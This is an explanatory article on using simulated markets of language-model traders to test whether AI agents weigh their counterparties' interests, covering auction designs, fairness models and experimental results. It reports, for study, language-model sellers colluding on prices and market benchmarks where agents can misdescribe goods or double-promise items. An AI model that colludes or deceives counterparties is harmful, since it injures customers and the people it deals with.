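# Simulated markets of language-model agents as tests of concern for others

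## What is a simulated market of language-model agents, and what counts as concern for others in it?

A simulated market of language-model agents is a computer program in which artificial traders buy and sell under fixed rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes each trader's decisions. The program sends the model a written description of the market's current state, the model replies with a price or a message, and the program calculates the result. An agent is the model together with its instructions, memory and available actions. The goods and money are usually imaginary, but the program logs every offer and trade, so researchers can measure who gained from a deal and by how much.

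Such logs bear on the old question of whether a trader gives any weight to what happens to the counterparty, meaning the agent on the other side of the deal or the person behind it. The question is now also a practical one. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let Claude agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees over one week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no employee approved a deal before it closed. Each agent worked for a principal, the user or firm it trades for, but each deal also involved a person on the other side who had given that agent no instructions.

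### How the work began

Economists first used these simulations to study people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), first drafted in 2023, treated the model as a cheap stand-in for a human subject. An experimenter can give the model a budget, a scenario or a political outlook. *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (Han, Wu and Xiao, August 2023) used GPT agents to study competition and collusion between firms.

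Two more elaborate environments followed that October. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction arena in which an auctioneer offers ten items one after another and bidders raise the price of each until only one bidder remains. Each bidder writes a plan before the sale, bids, updates a record of its budget and winnings, and rewrites the plan after every item. Chen and colleagues built the arena to test whether models plan well when money is scarce and the situation changes as rivals act. Their standard score counts only the bidder's own profit.

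In *CompeteAI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated 15 days in a small town with two restaurants and 50 customers, using GPT-4 for every restaurant and customer. Each day, each restaurant agent read its accounts, its customers' comments and its rival's menu. It then changed dishes, chefs or advertisements, and stored a summary of the day for later planning. Zhao and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly studied cooperation between agents and had done little work on competition.

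Simpler tests of generosity already existed. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player may refuse the split, and then both get nothing. Researchers tried both games on language models early on. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn that such results change with the wording of the instructions and that the classic games may already be in the training data. A model that offers half may just be repeating the usual answer. Memorized answers are less useful in a market, since every price depends on what the other traders have just done.

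Markets also come with a yardstick. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, chose theirs because economic theory predicts an exact price and quantity for it and because decades of human sessions exist for comparison. (The escape from the training data is only partial. The experiment they rebuilt dates from 1962 and is itself a classic.)

### One turn of an agent

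The economist Vernon Smith described that experiment in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He gave each student in a classroom a card with a private number on it and let them trade an imaginary good. Struski and colleagues' version has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom can trade one unit per round. The number on the card is the trader's reservation value, which is the most a buyer can pay, or the least a seller can take, without losing money. The buyers' and sellers' values both run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Each agent sees only its own value.

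A turn begins when the program picks an agent at random from those who have not yet traded in the round. Suppose it picks the seller with a reservation value of $1.25. The model behind that seller receives a text with a fixed part and a changing part. The fixed part opens with a role prompt, which tells the model it is a seller, and an objective prompt, which tells it to pursue the highest possible price and the largest profit. It then gives the number of traders and the rules of the exchange. The changing part lists earlier offers in the market and what happened to them, the agent's own past offers, and the current best bid and best ask. It also repeats the $1.25 and ends by asking whether the agent wants to announce an offer, and at what price.

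Suppose the best bid is $1.60 and the best ask is $2.40. If the model answers $2.39, the program posts that as the new best ask. If it answers $1.60 or less, a trade happens immediately at $1.60. An answer of $2.50 has no effect because it is not lower than the best ask. The program then adds a line to the history and picks another agent. There are five rounds of up to 300 turns each.

Other simulations vary the details of this routine. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the model first writes a plan of at most 100 words and then puts its bid between fixed tags so that the program can extract it. Simulations also differ in the agent's memory, which is text that the program gives back to the model, sometimes the full history and sometimes a summary. Chen and colleagues used a short record of budget, profit and items won, and had the auctioneer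 correct any mistakes in it.

The researchers set the profit goal, so an agent that bargains hard in this market is following its instructions. The prompt forbids sales below the reservation value, but the exchange does not block them. If the seller with a $1.25 reservation value sells at $1.00, the log records the same 25-cent loss whether the seller was being generous or made an arithmetic mistake.

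### Three ways to organise the trading

Smith's market is a double auction. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. In the classroom, the student with the $2.50 buyer's card might shout an offer to buy at $1.00, a seller might call out $3.60, and later offers would move closer together. EconPort's *Double Auction*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, traces the design to a classroom exercise that Edward Chamberlin published in 1948, in which students walked around and haggled in pairs. Smith made every offer public, and prices among human traders then settled near the theoretical prediction within a few rounds. Most large stock exchanges work on the same principle.

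In a posted-price market, sellers set prices and buyers take them or leave them, as in a shop. In the laboratory version described in EconPort's *Posted Offer Market* (2006), each seller privately chooses a price and the most it will sell, and then buyers shop one at a time in random order. Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984) found in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions* that, with human traders, prices tend to be higher in this kind of market than in a double auction, and traders together tend to realise less of the possible gain.

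*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses language models as the sellers in such a market. After each period, an agent sees all the prices and its own sales. Each agent is told to maximise long-run profit and cannot communicate with its rival. A demand formula represents the customers, so overcharging them lowers a computed measure of consumer welfare, but there are no customer agents to complain or walk away.

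An open marketplace with messages comes closest to ordinary online trade. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) pairs assistant agents, which act for customers, with service agents, which act for businesses. Agents can only search, send text messages, send order proposals, pay, and fetch new messages. At first, the assistants do not know which business can fill an order or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget, so both sides find out by exchanging messages.

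*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market with 31 actions, including editing a listing, sending a photo, inspecting an item at a meetup, leaving a rating and silently dropping a conversation. A seller can describe a worn phone as "like new" or promise it to two people. None of this is possible in the double auction of the 22 traders, because all units are identical and agents can send only prices. Price is therefore only one way an agent can treat a counterparty well or badly, and the market's rules determine which ways are available.

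### Where the gains come from

When a buyer who values a good at $3.25 buys it from a seller whose cost is $0.75, the two together are $2.50 better off. Economists call this gain the surplus. It equals the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the two split it. At a price of $2.00 each gets $1.25, while at $3.00 the seller gets $2.25 and the buyer gets $0.25.

The competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. In the market of 22 traders, counting the buyers and sellers willing to trade at each price is enough to find it. A trader who would exactly break even counts as willing.

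| Price | Buyers willing to buy | Sellers willing to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8 | 4 |
| $1.75 | 7 | 5 |
| $2.00 | 6 | 6 |
| $2.25 | 5 | 7 |
| $2.50 | 4 | 8 |

The two sides match only at a price of $2.00, with six trades. At a lower price some willing buyers find no seller and have a reason to bid more, and at a higher price some willing sellers find no buyer and have a reason to ask less. The six buyers value the good at $15.75 in total ($2.00, $2.25, up to $3.25), and the six sellers' costs add up to $8.25 ($0.75, $1.00, up to $2.00). The difference, $7.50, is the largest surplus this market can produce. Buyers and sellers get $3.75 each. The trade between the $2.00 buyer and the $2.00 seller adds nothing to the surplus, so the other five trades would produce the same total without it.

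More trades would not help. Smith noted that all 11 pairs could trade in such a market if the $3.25 buyer dealt with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on down. These trades would follow the rules, but nobody would gain anything from them.

Researchers usually grade a market by its allocative efficiency, the surplus realised as a share of the largest surplus possible, but this is a poor measure of how anyone was treated. Suppose every seller held out for $2.50, a supracompetitive price (one above the competitive equilibrium). Four buyers would still buy, and if the four cheapest sellers served them, the surplus would be $7.00, for an efficiency of 93%. But the buyers' surplus would fall from $3.75 to $1.50, while the sellers' would rise to $5.50. A test of concern for the counterparty therefore has to consider how the surplus is divided as well as its total.

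### A preference for what others receive

To have an other-regarding preference is to care, for its own sake, about what others receive. Keeping prices low to win repeat business does not show such a preference, because the customer's gain is only a means to the seller's.

Economists write such preferences as formulas. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed one that has become a standard. For two people it reads:

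U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

U is the person's utility, a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better. The person's own payoff is x, and the other's is y. The term max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the person is behind, or zero if the person is not behind, and α (alpha) is the utility lost for each dollar of that gap. The last term does the same for being ahead, with β (beta) as the utility lost for each dollar of advantage. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that α is no smaller than β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. With more than two people, the formula averages the gaps between the person and each of the others. A person with these preferences has inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs in either direction.

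If the $3.25 buyer and the $1.75 seller trade at $2.00, the buyer gains $1.25 and the seller $0.25, so the buyer's utility is 1.25 − β. At $2.50 each gains $0.75, and the buyer's utility is 0.75. The buyer prefers the higher price only if β is above one half. A buyer with a β of 0.3 dislikes the inequality, in the sense that the formula subtracts something for it, but this concern is too weak to make the buyer prefer $2.50 to $2.00.

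A simpler form makes the weight on the other person explicit:

V = x + w · y

V again ranks outcomes, and w, the weight on the other's payoff, is zero for a selfish trader and one for a trader who values the other's dollar as much as its own. The two forms agree for a person who is ahead, whose Fehr-Schmidt utility rearranges to (1 − β) · x + β · y. This is equivalent to w = β / (1 − β), so w is one when β is one half. For a person who is behind, the utility becomes (1 + α) · x − α · y, and the weight on the other's payoff is negative, so inequity aversion is not always kindness. An inequity-averse seller may refuse a trade that would earn it a quarter if the buyer would earn much more.

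A small w can still affect an agent's behavior when the harm to the counterparty is much larger than the agent's gain. Suppose a lie about an item's condition earns the seller $10 and costs the buyer $50. A seller with a w of 0.25 does not tell the lie, because its value to the seller is $10 − 0.25 × $50 = −$2.50. If the buyer stood to lose only $30, the same seller would lie, because the value would be $2.50.

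Both formulas need the other party's payoff as an input. Fehr and Schmidt worked with experiments in which the players knew how everyone's payoffs were determined. The 22 traders have access only to their own reservation values, so an agent trying to split a surplus equally would have to guess its size.

### Behaviour, preference and motive

"The agent showed concern for its counterparty" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

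On the most modest reading, an agent shows concern for others when its behaviour is good for the counterparty. Suppose the seller with a cost of $0.75 accepts a bid of $1.00 from the buyer with a value of $3.25, while other trades are closing near $2.00. The buyer gains $2.25 where it might have gained $1.25, and this can be checked in the log. Payoffs are harder to establish in richer markets. Wang and colleagues point out that a sale both parties have confirmed may still have left the buyer without the promised item, so they check agents' claims against separate records of who owned each item and what condition it was in.

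A stronger reading is that the agent's choices fit an other-regarding preference, meaning that some formula with weight on the counterparty's payoff would rank the options as the agent did. If the seller could have had $2.00 for certain, accepting $1.00 fits a w of one or more, but not inequity aversion, because the seller ends up far behind the buyer. But a single choice usually fits more than one preference, and this one also fits plain selfishness if the seller thought its chance of getting $2.00 later was below one in five. At a 15% chance, for example, holding out for $2.00 would earn the seller about $0.19 on average, less than the sure $0.25 from accepting $1.00.

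On the strongest reading, concern is a matter of motive, and the agent must have acted as it did because of what the counterparty would receive. An example from CompeteAI shows how an action can fit the other two readings without establishing this one. When customers with diabetes wanted less sugar, a restaurant agent added a sugar-free berry parfait to its menu. The customers were better off, and an agent that gave weight to their welfare would have chosen to add the parfait. But so would an agent that wanted to take customers from the rival restaurant it was set up to compete with. Zhao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorised popular business theories, which may partly explain the choice.

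Motive is also difficult to establish with the usual methods. Fehr and Schmidt knowingly simplified their formula so that it ranks outcomes without explicitly accounting for intentions. They describe people in competitive markets as behaving "as if" they cared only for their own payoff, which leaves open whether they do. Fish and colleagues call the models' "intentions" opaque even to their developers, so they study what the agents do. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Struski and colleagues caution that this text may not reflect the computation behind the decision.

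The deals an agent makes can differ from what its concern for others would suggest. An agent whose objective prompt asks for fair deals may split every surplus evenly only because it was told to. But an agent with some regard for the buyer may still push for the highest price it can get, because it is selling for a principal who is entitled to its loyalty.

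## Can trading behaviour reveal concern for others at all?

In some markets, trading behaviour cannot reveal concern for others, even in principle. Under certain strict conditions, a trader who cares a great deal about other people buys and sells exactly what a selfish trader would, so nobody could distinguish the two even with a complete record of their trades. But a small change in a market's rules can mean that these conditions no longer hold.

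### The generous shopper

*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) proves that people's behaviour in the competitive equilibrium of a large market cannot reveal other-regarding preferences if their preferences are separable. Preferences are separable if a person's ranking of their own possible purchases does not depend on what other people have or can afford.

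Suppose Ana has $10 to spend on bread and coffee, which cost $1 each, and likes six loaves and four coffees best. Her neighbour Ben is poor, and she would be happier if he had more. But her preferences are separable, meaning that how much Ben has does not affect how she ranks combinations of bread and coffee for herself. Ana is also one shopper among thousands, so her purchases do not change the price of bread or what Ben can afford. She therefore buys six loaves and four coffees, just as she would if she did not care about Ben.

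In symbols, Ana's utility has the form

U = V(m(x), others)

where x is her basket, m(x) is how good that basket is for her taken alone, and "others" stands for everything that other people consume and can afford. V rises whenever m(x) rises. Ana's shopping changes only m(x), so the best she can do in the shop is to make m(x) as large as possible, and a selfish person with the same tastes would do the same. Adding a term for Ben's well-being makes no difference to her basket, no matter how heavily Ana weights it.

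Now suppose instead that Ana feels awkward drinking coffee while Ben goes without, and buys eight loaves and two coffees whenever he is short of money. These preferences are not separable. An observer who saw her shop in good times and bad could work out that Ben's circumstances matter to her. (It would still be unclear why. People who follow fashion also change what they buy when their neighbours do.)

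Dufwenberg and colleagues proved that separable preferences produce selfish-looking demand and that, given some smoothness, only separable preferences do. If everyone's preferences are separable and everyone always wants more for themselves, the economy has the same equilibria as one full of selfish people with the same tastes. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion satisfies separability. The requirement that people always want more for themselves excludes anyone so uncomfortable at being ahead that they would leave money unspent, which an observer could notice. Fehr and Schmidt also exclude such people by assuming that β is below 1.

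Ana may still care about others. Schmidt (2009), in *Social Preferences and Competition*, describes a society in which many rich people all care about the poor. None of them gives, because one person's gift would cost the giver something and barely help the poor as a group. Yet all the rich would be better off under a tax that made them all contribute. Their purchases don't reveal their concern for the poor, though a vote on the tax could.

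### Why fair-minded sellers outbid each other

The theorem assumes that traders take prices as given, but the agents in a simulated market usually name prices themselves. Fehr and Schmidt analysed a small game in which traders do name prices, and the result is nearly as discouraging. Several proposers, like sellers competing for one buyer, each offer a single responder a share of a fixed sum. The responder accepts or rejects the highest offer, with ties broken at random. If the responder accepts, the proposer who made that offer keeps the rest and the other proposers get nothing. If the responder rejects it, everyone gets nothing.

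Suppose two proposers, Carla and Dan, are competing over a sum of $10, and both have strong inequity aversion, with an α of 2 and a β of 0.8. In an ultimatum game, where she would have no rival, Carla would offer the responder $5 even if she knew the responder would accept less, because her β is above one half. With three people in the game, the formula averages the gaps between her payoff and those of the other two.

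Suppose Carla and Dan both offer $5. If Carla wins the draw, she and the responder have $5 each and Dan has nothing. Her average lead over the other two is $2.50, so her utility is 5 − 0.8 × 2.50 = 3. If she loses, she has nothing while Dan and the responder have $5 each, so her utility is 0 − 2 × 5 = −10. Her average utility across the two outcomes is −3.50. If she raises her offer to $5.10, she wins for certain and her utility is 2.74.

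The same calculation at higher offers gives the following.

| Both offer | Carla's utility if she wins the draw | If she loses it | Average | If she offers 10 cents more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3.00 | −10.00 | −3.50 | 2.74 |
| $7 | −2.20 | −10.00 | −6.10 | −2.46 |
| $9 | −7.40 | −10.00 | −8.70 | −7.66 |

Carla dislikes the outcome more as the offers rise, but she keeps outbidding Dan because losing would leave her with nothing and would not prevent the inequality. As the column for losing shows, Dan and the responder would then have $10 between them whatever the offer was, so she would be equally far behind on average.

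For offers s of $5 or more, Carla is better off winning than losing by (10 − s) · (1 + α − β/2), which is positive as long as any money is left. She also prefers winning below $5, where a very low offer might be rejected. The bidding can therefore settle only at the full $10, where Carla gets nothing whether or not she lowers her own offer, because Dan is offering everything. Since α has a positive sign, the more Carla hates being behind, the more she gains by outbidding Dan.

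A proposer who put a weight w on the others' payoffs would not behave differently. Outbidding Dan moves money from him to Carla, and a proposer with any w below one would rather have money herself than let either of them have it. Fehr and Schmidt report that when experimenters ran the game with nine human proposers in four countries, the responder ended up with everything after five or six periods. Ultimatum games in the same countries had produced far more equal splits.

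### The double auction, and traders who want nothing

In a simple double auction, the argument holds even without separability, a condition on how people choose among different goods, because a trader with one unit to sell has only its own gain to choose. In the 22-trader market from Struski and colleagues' experiment, with everyone trading at the competitive price of $2.00, the seller with a cost of $0.75 gains $1.25. If this seller stays out, it loses that gain, but the remaining sellers can still serve all five buyers who would gain at $2.00. The only buyer left without a unit values it at $2.00 and would have gained nothing, so no buyer's gain need change. Asking for $2.10 would not help the seller either, since others will sell at $2.00.

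In such a position, the trader's only real decision is whether to take its own gain. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an extra dollar that leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged is worth at least 1 − β, which is always positive, so an inequity-averse seller takes it. So would an altruistic or a spiteful one. This argument depends on trading rules that give the seller no way to offer a buyer a better price.

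Traders can also reach the competitive outcome without any preferences at all. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that made random bids and offers. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a market with six of these programs on each side. Each seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The market realised about 99% of the possible surplus, practically the same as a market of human students.

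How much the market's rules contribute to efficient outcomes is disputed. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that refusing to trade at a loss is a feature of the traders, not of the rules. A real exchange cannot enforce such a limit because it has no information about how much a buyer values the good. Without the limit, the random traders did not reach efficient outcomes. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge, since the typical spread of prices within a trading period was about five times as large as with people.

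Their objection is sound for real exchanges, but a simulation can store every trader's value. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a double auction for language models, the program treats any bid above the buyer's value as invalid, so the limit is one of that market's rules. Nobody in this dispute thinks the random traders wanted anything for themselves or for anyone else. High efficiency in a market of language models is therefore not evidence of good intentions, or even of competence.

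An even split of the surplus is not evidence of concern for others either. Suppose a random seller with a cost of $80 meets a random buyer with a value of $100, and they trade halfway between their two prices whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. The average trade price is $90, which gives each side $10 of the $20 surplus. A researcher who found that average in a log might well call the traders fair, even though they chose their prices at random.

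### What happens when a bid meets an ask

Whether a seller can give anything away depends on how the program sets the price when two offers cross. In Struski and colleagues' market, trades happen at the standing quote, the price of the offer that was already there. A seller who asks for $1.00 when the best bid is $1.90 therefore receives $1.90, just as it would if it had asked for $1.90, so an intention to be generous doesn't affect the price. The log records the $1.00 ask, but a selfish seller who knew the rule could have asked for the same amount without losing any money.

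Under the midpoint rule, a seller who lowers its ask gives up money to the buyer. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, setting the price at the average of the matched bid and ask. Its sellers value each lot of metal at $80 and its buyers at $100. If a buyer bids $94 and a seller asks $92, they trade at $93, so the seller earns $13 and the buyer gains $7. If the seller asks $80 instead, they trade at $87, and $6 of the seller's gain goes to the buyer.

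When the price is the midpoint between the bid and the ask, a low ask can still be selfish, because it makes a trade more likely. Suppose a seller with a cost of $80 does not know the bid and thinks $90 and $94 equally likely. Asking $94 earns it $14 half the time, or $7 on average. Asking $90 always produces a trade and earns $11 on average. A selfish seller would therefore ask $90, so a researcher should not read that ask as a $4 gift. Caution cannot explain an ask of $80, which would earn the seller only $6 on average, but a mistake could.

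The standing-quote rule also leaves some room for generosity, in the quotes that traders post. With a best bid of $1.60 and a best ask of $2.40, a seller can post a new ask of $1.70 when $2.39 would have been enough to become the best ask. The next buyer to accept then pays $1.70. A researcher looking for concern in such a market should examine the standing quotes and ignore how far an accepting order overshoots them. Even then, a low ask doesn't establish concern, because a seller in a hurry posts low asks too.

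*Artificial Institutions* (2026) runs language models under five sets of rules. In its call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and the price is the rounded midpoint, so a seller can benefit the buyer by asking less. In its continuous double auction, an agent that accepts a standing offer does not name a price. A model with the same regard for its counterparties in both markets could therefore look generous in one and indifferent in the other.

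### When competition leaves concern visible

Schmidt accepts that competition often hides concern for others and asks when it does not. In Schmidt's account, other-regarding preferences are irrelevant in a competitive market if and only if preferences are separable and contracts are complete. A complete contract specifies everything that matters about the good in every possible situation, and a court can enforce it. Under such a contract, the price only divides the surplus, and neither side has anything left to decide after the deal.

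A job is the standard example of an incomplete contract, since no employer can write down everything a worker should do. To work through Schmidt's model of a job, suppose a firm earns $10 from a worker who does the bare minimum, plus $6 for each unit of extra effort. For the worker, e units of extra effort are as bad as losing e²/2 dollars, and the worker could get $2 elsewhere. A fair-minded worker wants to end up with as much as the firm, but does nothing extra for a firm that has already taken the larger share.

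If the firm pays $2, it gets the minimum effort and earns $8. If it pays $33, the fair-minded worker supplies six units of effort. The firm then earns 10 + 36 − 33 = $13, so the generous wage is more profitable. The worker also comes out $13 ahead, after subtracting $18 for the effort and the $2 available elsewhere. A selfish worker would take the $33 and do the minimum, leaving the firm with a loss of $23.

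The firm in this example cares only about profit, so its high wage is not evidence of concern for the worker. The evidence of concern is in the worker's effort, which the worker chooses after the wage is settled and which the firm cannot enforce. In a market for goods, the seller is often in the worker's position. After the buyer has paid, the seller may still decide how carefully to pack the item, or whether to send the better of two units. A seller has this freedom even under a detailed contract when the buyer cannot observe quality. The freedom is greatest with a credence good, where the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the service was needed or properly delivered.

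Repeated dealings make this evidence harder to interpret. Schmidt reports an experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr in which effort could range from 1 to 10. Average effort was 3.3 when firms and workers met only once, and 6.9 when firms could rehire the same worker. Some of that increase comes from selfish workers who behave well to keep their reputation. Schmidt's explanation predicts that these workers begin to shirk in the last few periods, while fair-minded workers keep up their effort. So a worker's effort when no future dealings are at stake is much better evidence of concern for others than the higher average.

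Competition can strengthen this kind of good behaviour. In an experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, employers could see how hard a worker had tried in the last three periods. Average effort was 4.7 when each employer faced just one worker, and 7.3 when employers competed for workers and workers for jobs, because competition made a good reputation worth more. So competition doesn't always drive decent treatment out of a market, but this result is little evidence that the workers cared about their employers.

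Schmidt's other exception is uncertainty. An inequity-averse investor may buy the same risky assets as everyone else, even poor ones, to avoid falling behind if those assets rise in value. The investor's preferences are then not separable, because the best purchase depends on what other investors hold. Concern about others does affect trading in this case, but the concern is about the investor's own rank and does not benefit the counterparty.

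The number of traders also matters. *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2008) starts with an ultimatum game and then adds competing responders or a competing proposer.

| Players | Responder's average share of the sum |
|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 42% |
| One proposer, two responders | about 20% |
| One proposer, five responders | 12–14% |
| Two proposers, one responder | about 75% |

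One rival was enough to produce most of the effect of competition. But with two proposers the responder got 75% of the sum, not the 100% that the Carla and Dan calculation predicts. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the gap to decision errors. A proposer who expects the rival to make a mistake and offer too little has no reason to offer the whole sum. Fairness as Fehr and Schmidt model it doesn't explain the gap, because their model also predicts 100%.

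The responders' choices did reflect a concern for fairness. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, whether or not there are rivals. These responders rejected low offers less often when they expected a rival to accept, since refusing no longer prevented the unequal outcome. No single acceptance shows this pattern, which was visible only because the experiment varied the competition. The pattern shows that responders disliked being treated badly, which is different from being kind.

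Fehr and Schmidt found that one extra move restores the influence of fairness even with many competitors. The responder can choose any offer, and the chosen proposer can then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. With the numbers used above, Carla would withdraw any offer that gave the responder more than about $6.15, because she prefers zero for everyone to being so far behind. The responder now has a reason to turn down $9 and take $6. A pure altruist would never withdraw, so this change of rules can reveal inequity aversion while leaving altruism hidden.

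### Which decisions carry information

A decision can be evidence of concern for the counterparty only if it changes what the counterparty receives and the kinder option leaves the agent with less. The smaller the agent's loss relative to the counterparty's gain, the weaker the concern that the decision can reveal. The table compares several decisions on this scale. Its last column gives the weight w on the counterparty's payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between the options, which is the agent's loss divided by the counterparty's gain.

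| Decision | Cost to the agent | Gain to the counterparty | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask $1.00 instead of $1.90 when the standing bid is $1.90 | $0 | $0 | none |
| Ask $80 instead of $92 against a bid of $94, at the midpoint price | $6 | $6 | 1 |
| Post a price of $1.75 instead of $2.00 as the only seller | $0.50 | $1.50 | 0.33 |
| Admit a defect that would cost the buyer $50, and lose $10 | $10 | $50 | 0.20 |
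| Supply one unit of effort after receiving a fixed wage | $0.50 | $6 | 0.08 |

In the third row, one seller, who can produce any number of units at $0.75 each, faces the 11 buyers from the market of 22 traders. At $2.00 it sells six units and earns $7.50. At $1.75 it sells seven and earns $7.00, while the buyers' surplus rises from $3.75 to $5.25. The buyers gain more than the seller loses because the lower price brings in a new trade. If the seller had a rival, cutting the price would be much weaker evidence of concern for others, since a selfish seller would also do it to take customers.

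Haggling over a single sale can reveal only strong concern for the buyer. Once both sides are going to trade anyway, a lower price moves money from seller to buyer dollar for dollar, so an agent will lower its price only if it values the buyer's dollar at least as much as its own. An agent that values the buyer's dollar half as much as its own (w = 0.5) would demand the highest price it could get in every sale but would still admit the defect. Researchers who saw only its prices would conclude that it does not care about buyers at all. Decisions about honesty and quality can reveal much weaker concern, because a small sacrifice by the agent often prevents a large loss to the buyer.

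These thresholds assume that the agent knows both amounts. A seller who doesn't know that the defect will cost the buyer $50 may stay silent without being callous, and one who overestimates its chance of being caught may confess out of self-interest. Future business matters too, because a seller who expects another $15 of business from a satisfied buyer gains by admitting the defect, even with a w of zero. The most informative decision is therefore one the agent makes after the price is settled, with a buyer it will never meet again, when it knows how each option would affect that buyer. Even then, a kind choice could come from an instruction or a mistake, which the test design has to rule out separately.

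## How do language models treat the other side in double auctions?

In double auctions run so far, language models have mostly bargained hard, sometimes so hard that buyer and seller both missed a profitable deal. A few agents have also made offers that look like gifts. Knowing how people trade in the same market helps in interpreting both behaviors.

### Smith's students and the first replication

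Smith's session with 11 buyers and 11 sellers ran for five periods, and theory predicts six trades in each. The students made five trades in each of the first three periods, then seven, then six. From the first period to the last, the average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03, and the typical distance of prices from the predicted $2.00 (their standard deviation around it) fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents. Theory also predicts that the five buyers with values below $2.00 and the five sellers with costs above it will not trade. Only one of these buyers and one of these sellers did, both in the fourth period.

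Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave the same 22 numbers to 22 ChatGPT-4 sessions. The agents made six trades in four of the five rounds and five in the other, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20. But the prices did not settle down, and their typical distance from $2.00 was 8 cents in the first round, then 40, 23, 24 and 5. Jia and Yuan concluded that the models could not reach equilibrium because, unlike people, they did not learn from earlier rounds. A single run of the market is weak support for that conclusion, especially as prices in the last round were closer to $2.00 than the students' prices were in any round.

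### Twenty-two copies of one model

Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each of three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 traders in a market used the same model. The table compares each model's average over ten runs with Smith's single session. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figure for the students.

| Measure | Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
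|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades (theory: 6) | Smith's students | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Average price (theory: $2.00) | Smith's students | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 | $2.29 | $2.20 | $2.19 | $2.13 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 | $2.26 | $2.18 | $2.26 | $2.24 |
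| | GPT-5.4 | $2.00 | $1.87 | $1.96 | $2.13 | $1.82 |
| Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Smith's students | 24¢ | 16¢ | 10¢ | 11¢ | 7¢ |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 55¢ | 36¢ | 25¢ | 27¢ | 23¢ |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49¢ | 41¢ | 51¢ | 42¢ | 56¢ |
| | GPT-5.4 | 40¢ | 44¢ | 37¢ | 38¢ | 31¢ |
| Allocative efficiency | GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
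| | GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |

No model matched the students. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, and its prices were about as scattered in the last round as the students' were in the first. GPT-5.4 did worst, and its traders realised about $2.70 of the $7.50 available in the fourth round.

The trouble was that when an agent improved on the best price, it usually did so by only one cent. This keeps as much profit as possible if the offer is accepted, but it is slow. Closing a gap between a $1.60 bid and a $2.40 ask in one-cent steps takes about 80 offers, more than a quarter of the turns in a round, and rivals can immediately beat a one-cent improvement.

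A trader can trade at any time by accepting the best price on the other side, which is called crossing the spread. Gemini agents did this when the gap between the best bid and the best ask was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ended before it did.

"Greedy" is not quite the right word for the GPT-5.4 agents, because they did not serve themselves well either. When the best bid is $1.95 and the best ask is $2.05, the seller with a cost of $0.75 earns $1.20 by accepting the bid, or $1.30 by holding out and selling at the ask. Holding out raises the seller's expected profit only if the risk of no sale is below about 8%. Traders in GPT-5.4's markets made about three trades a round when six were possible, so many of them were running a much larger risk. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise profit but no guidance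 on how to weigh a better price against the chance of no deal.

Concern for the buyer would make this seller cross the spread sooner. Suppose the seller gives half weight to the buyer's gain (w = 0.5), and the buyer values the good at $3.25 and would otherwise go without. Holding out then risks the buyer's gain as well as the seller's own, so it is worthwhile only if the risk of no sale is below about 3%. But a seller who cares only about itself would also cross sooner if it thought that risk was high, and nobody measured how high the agents thought it was.

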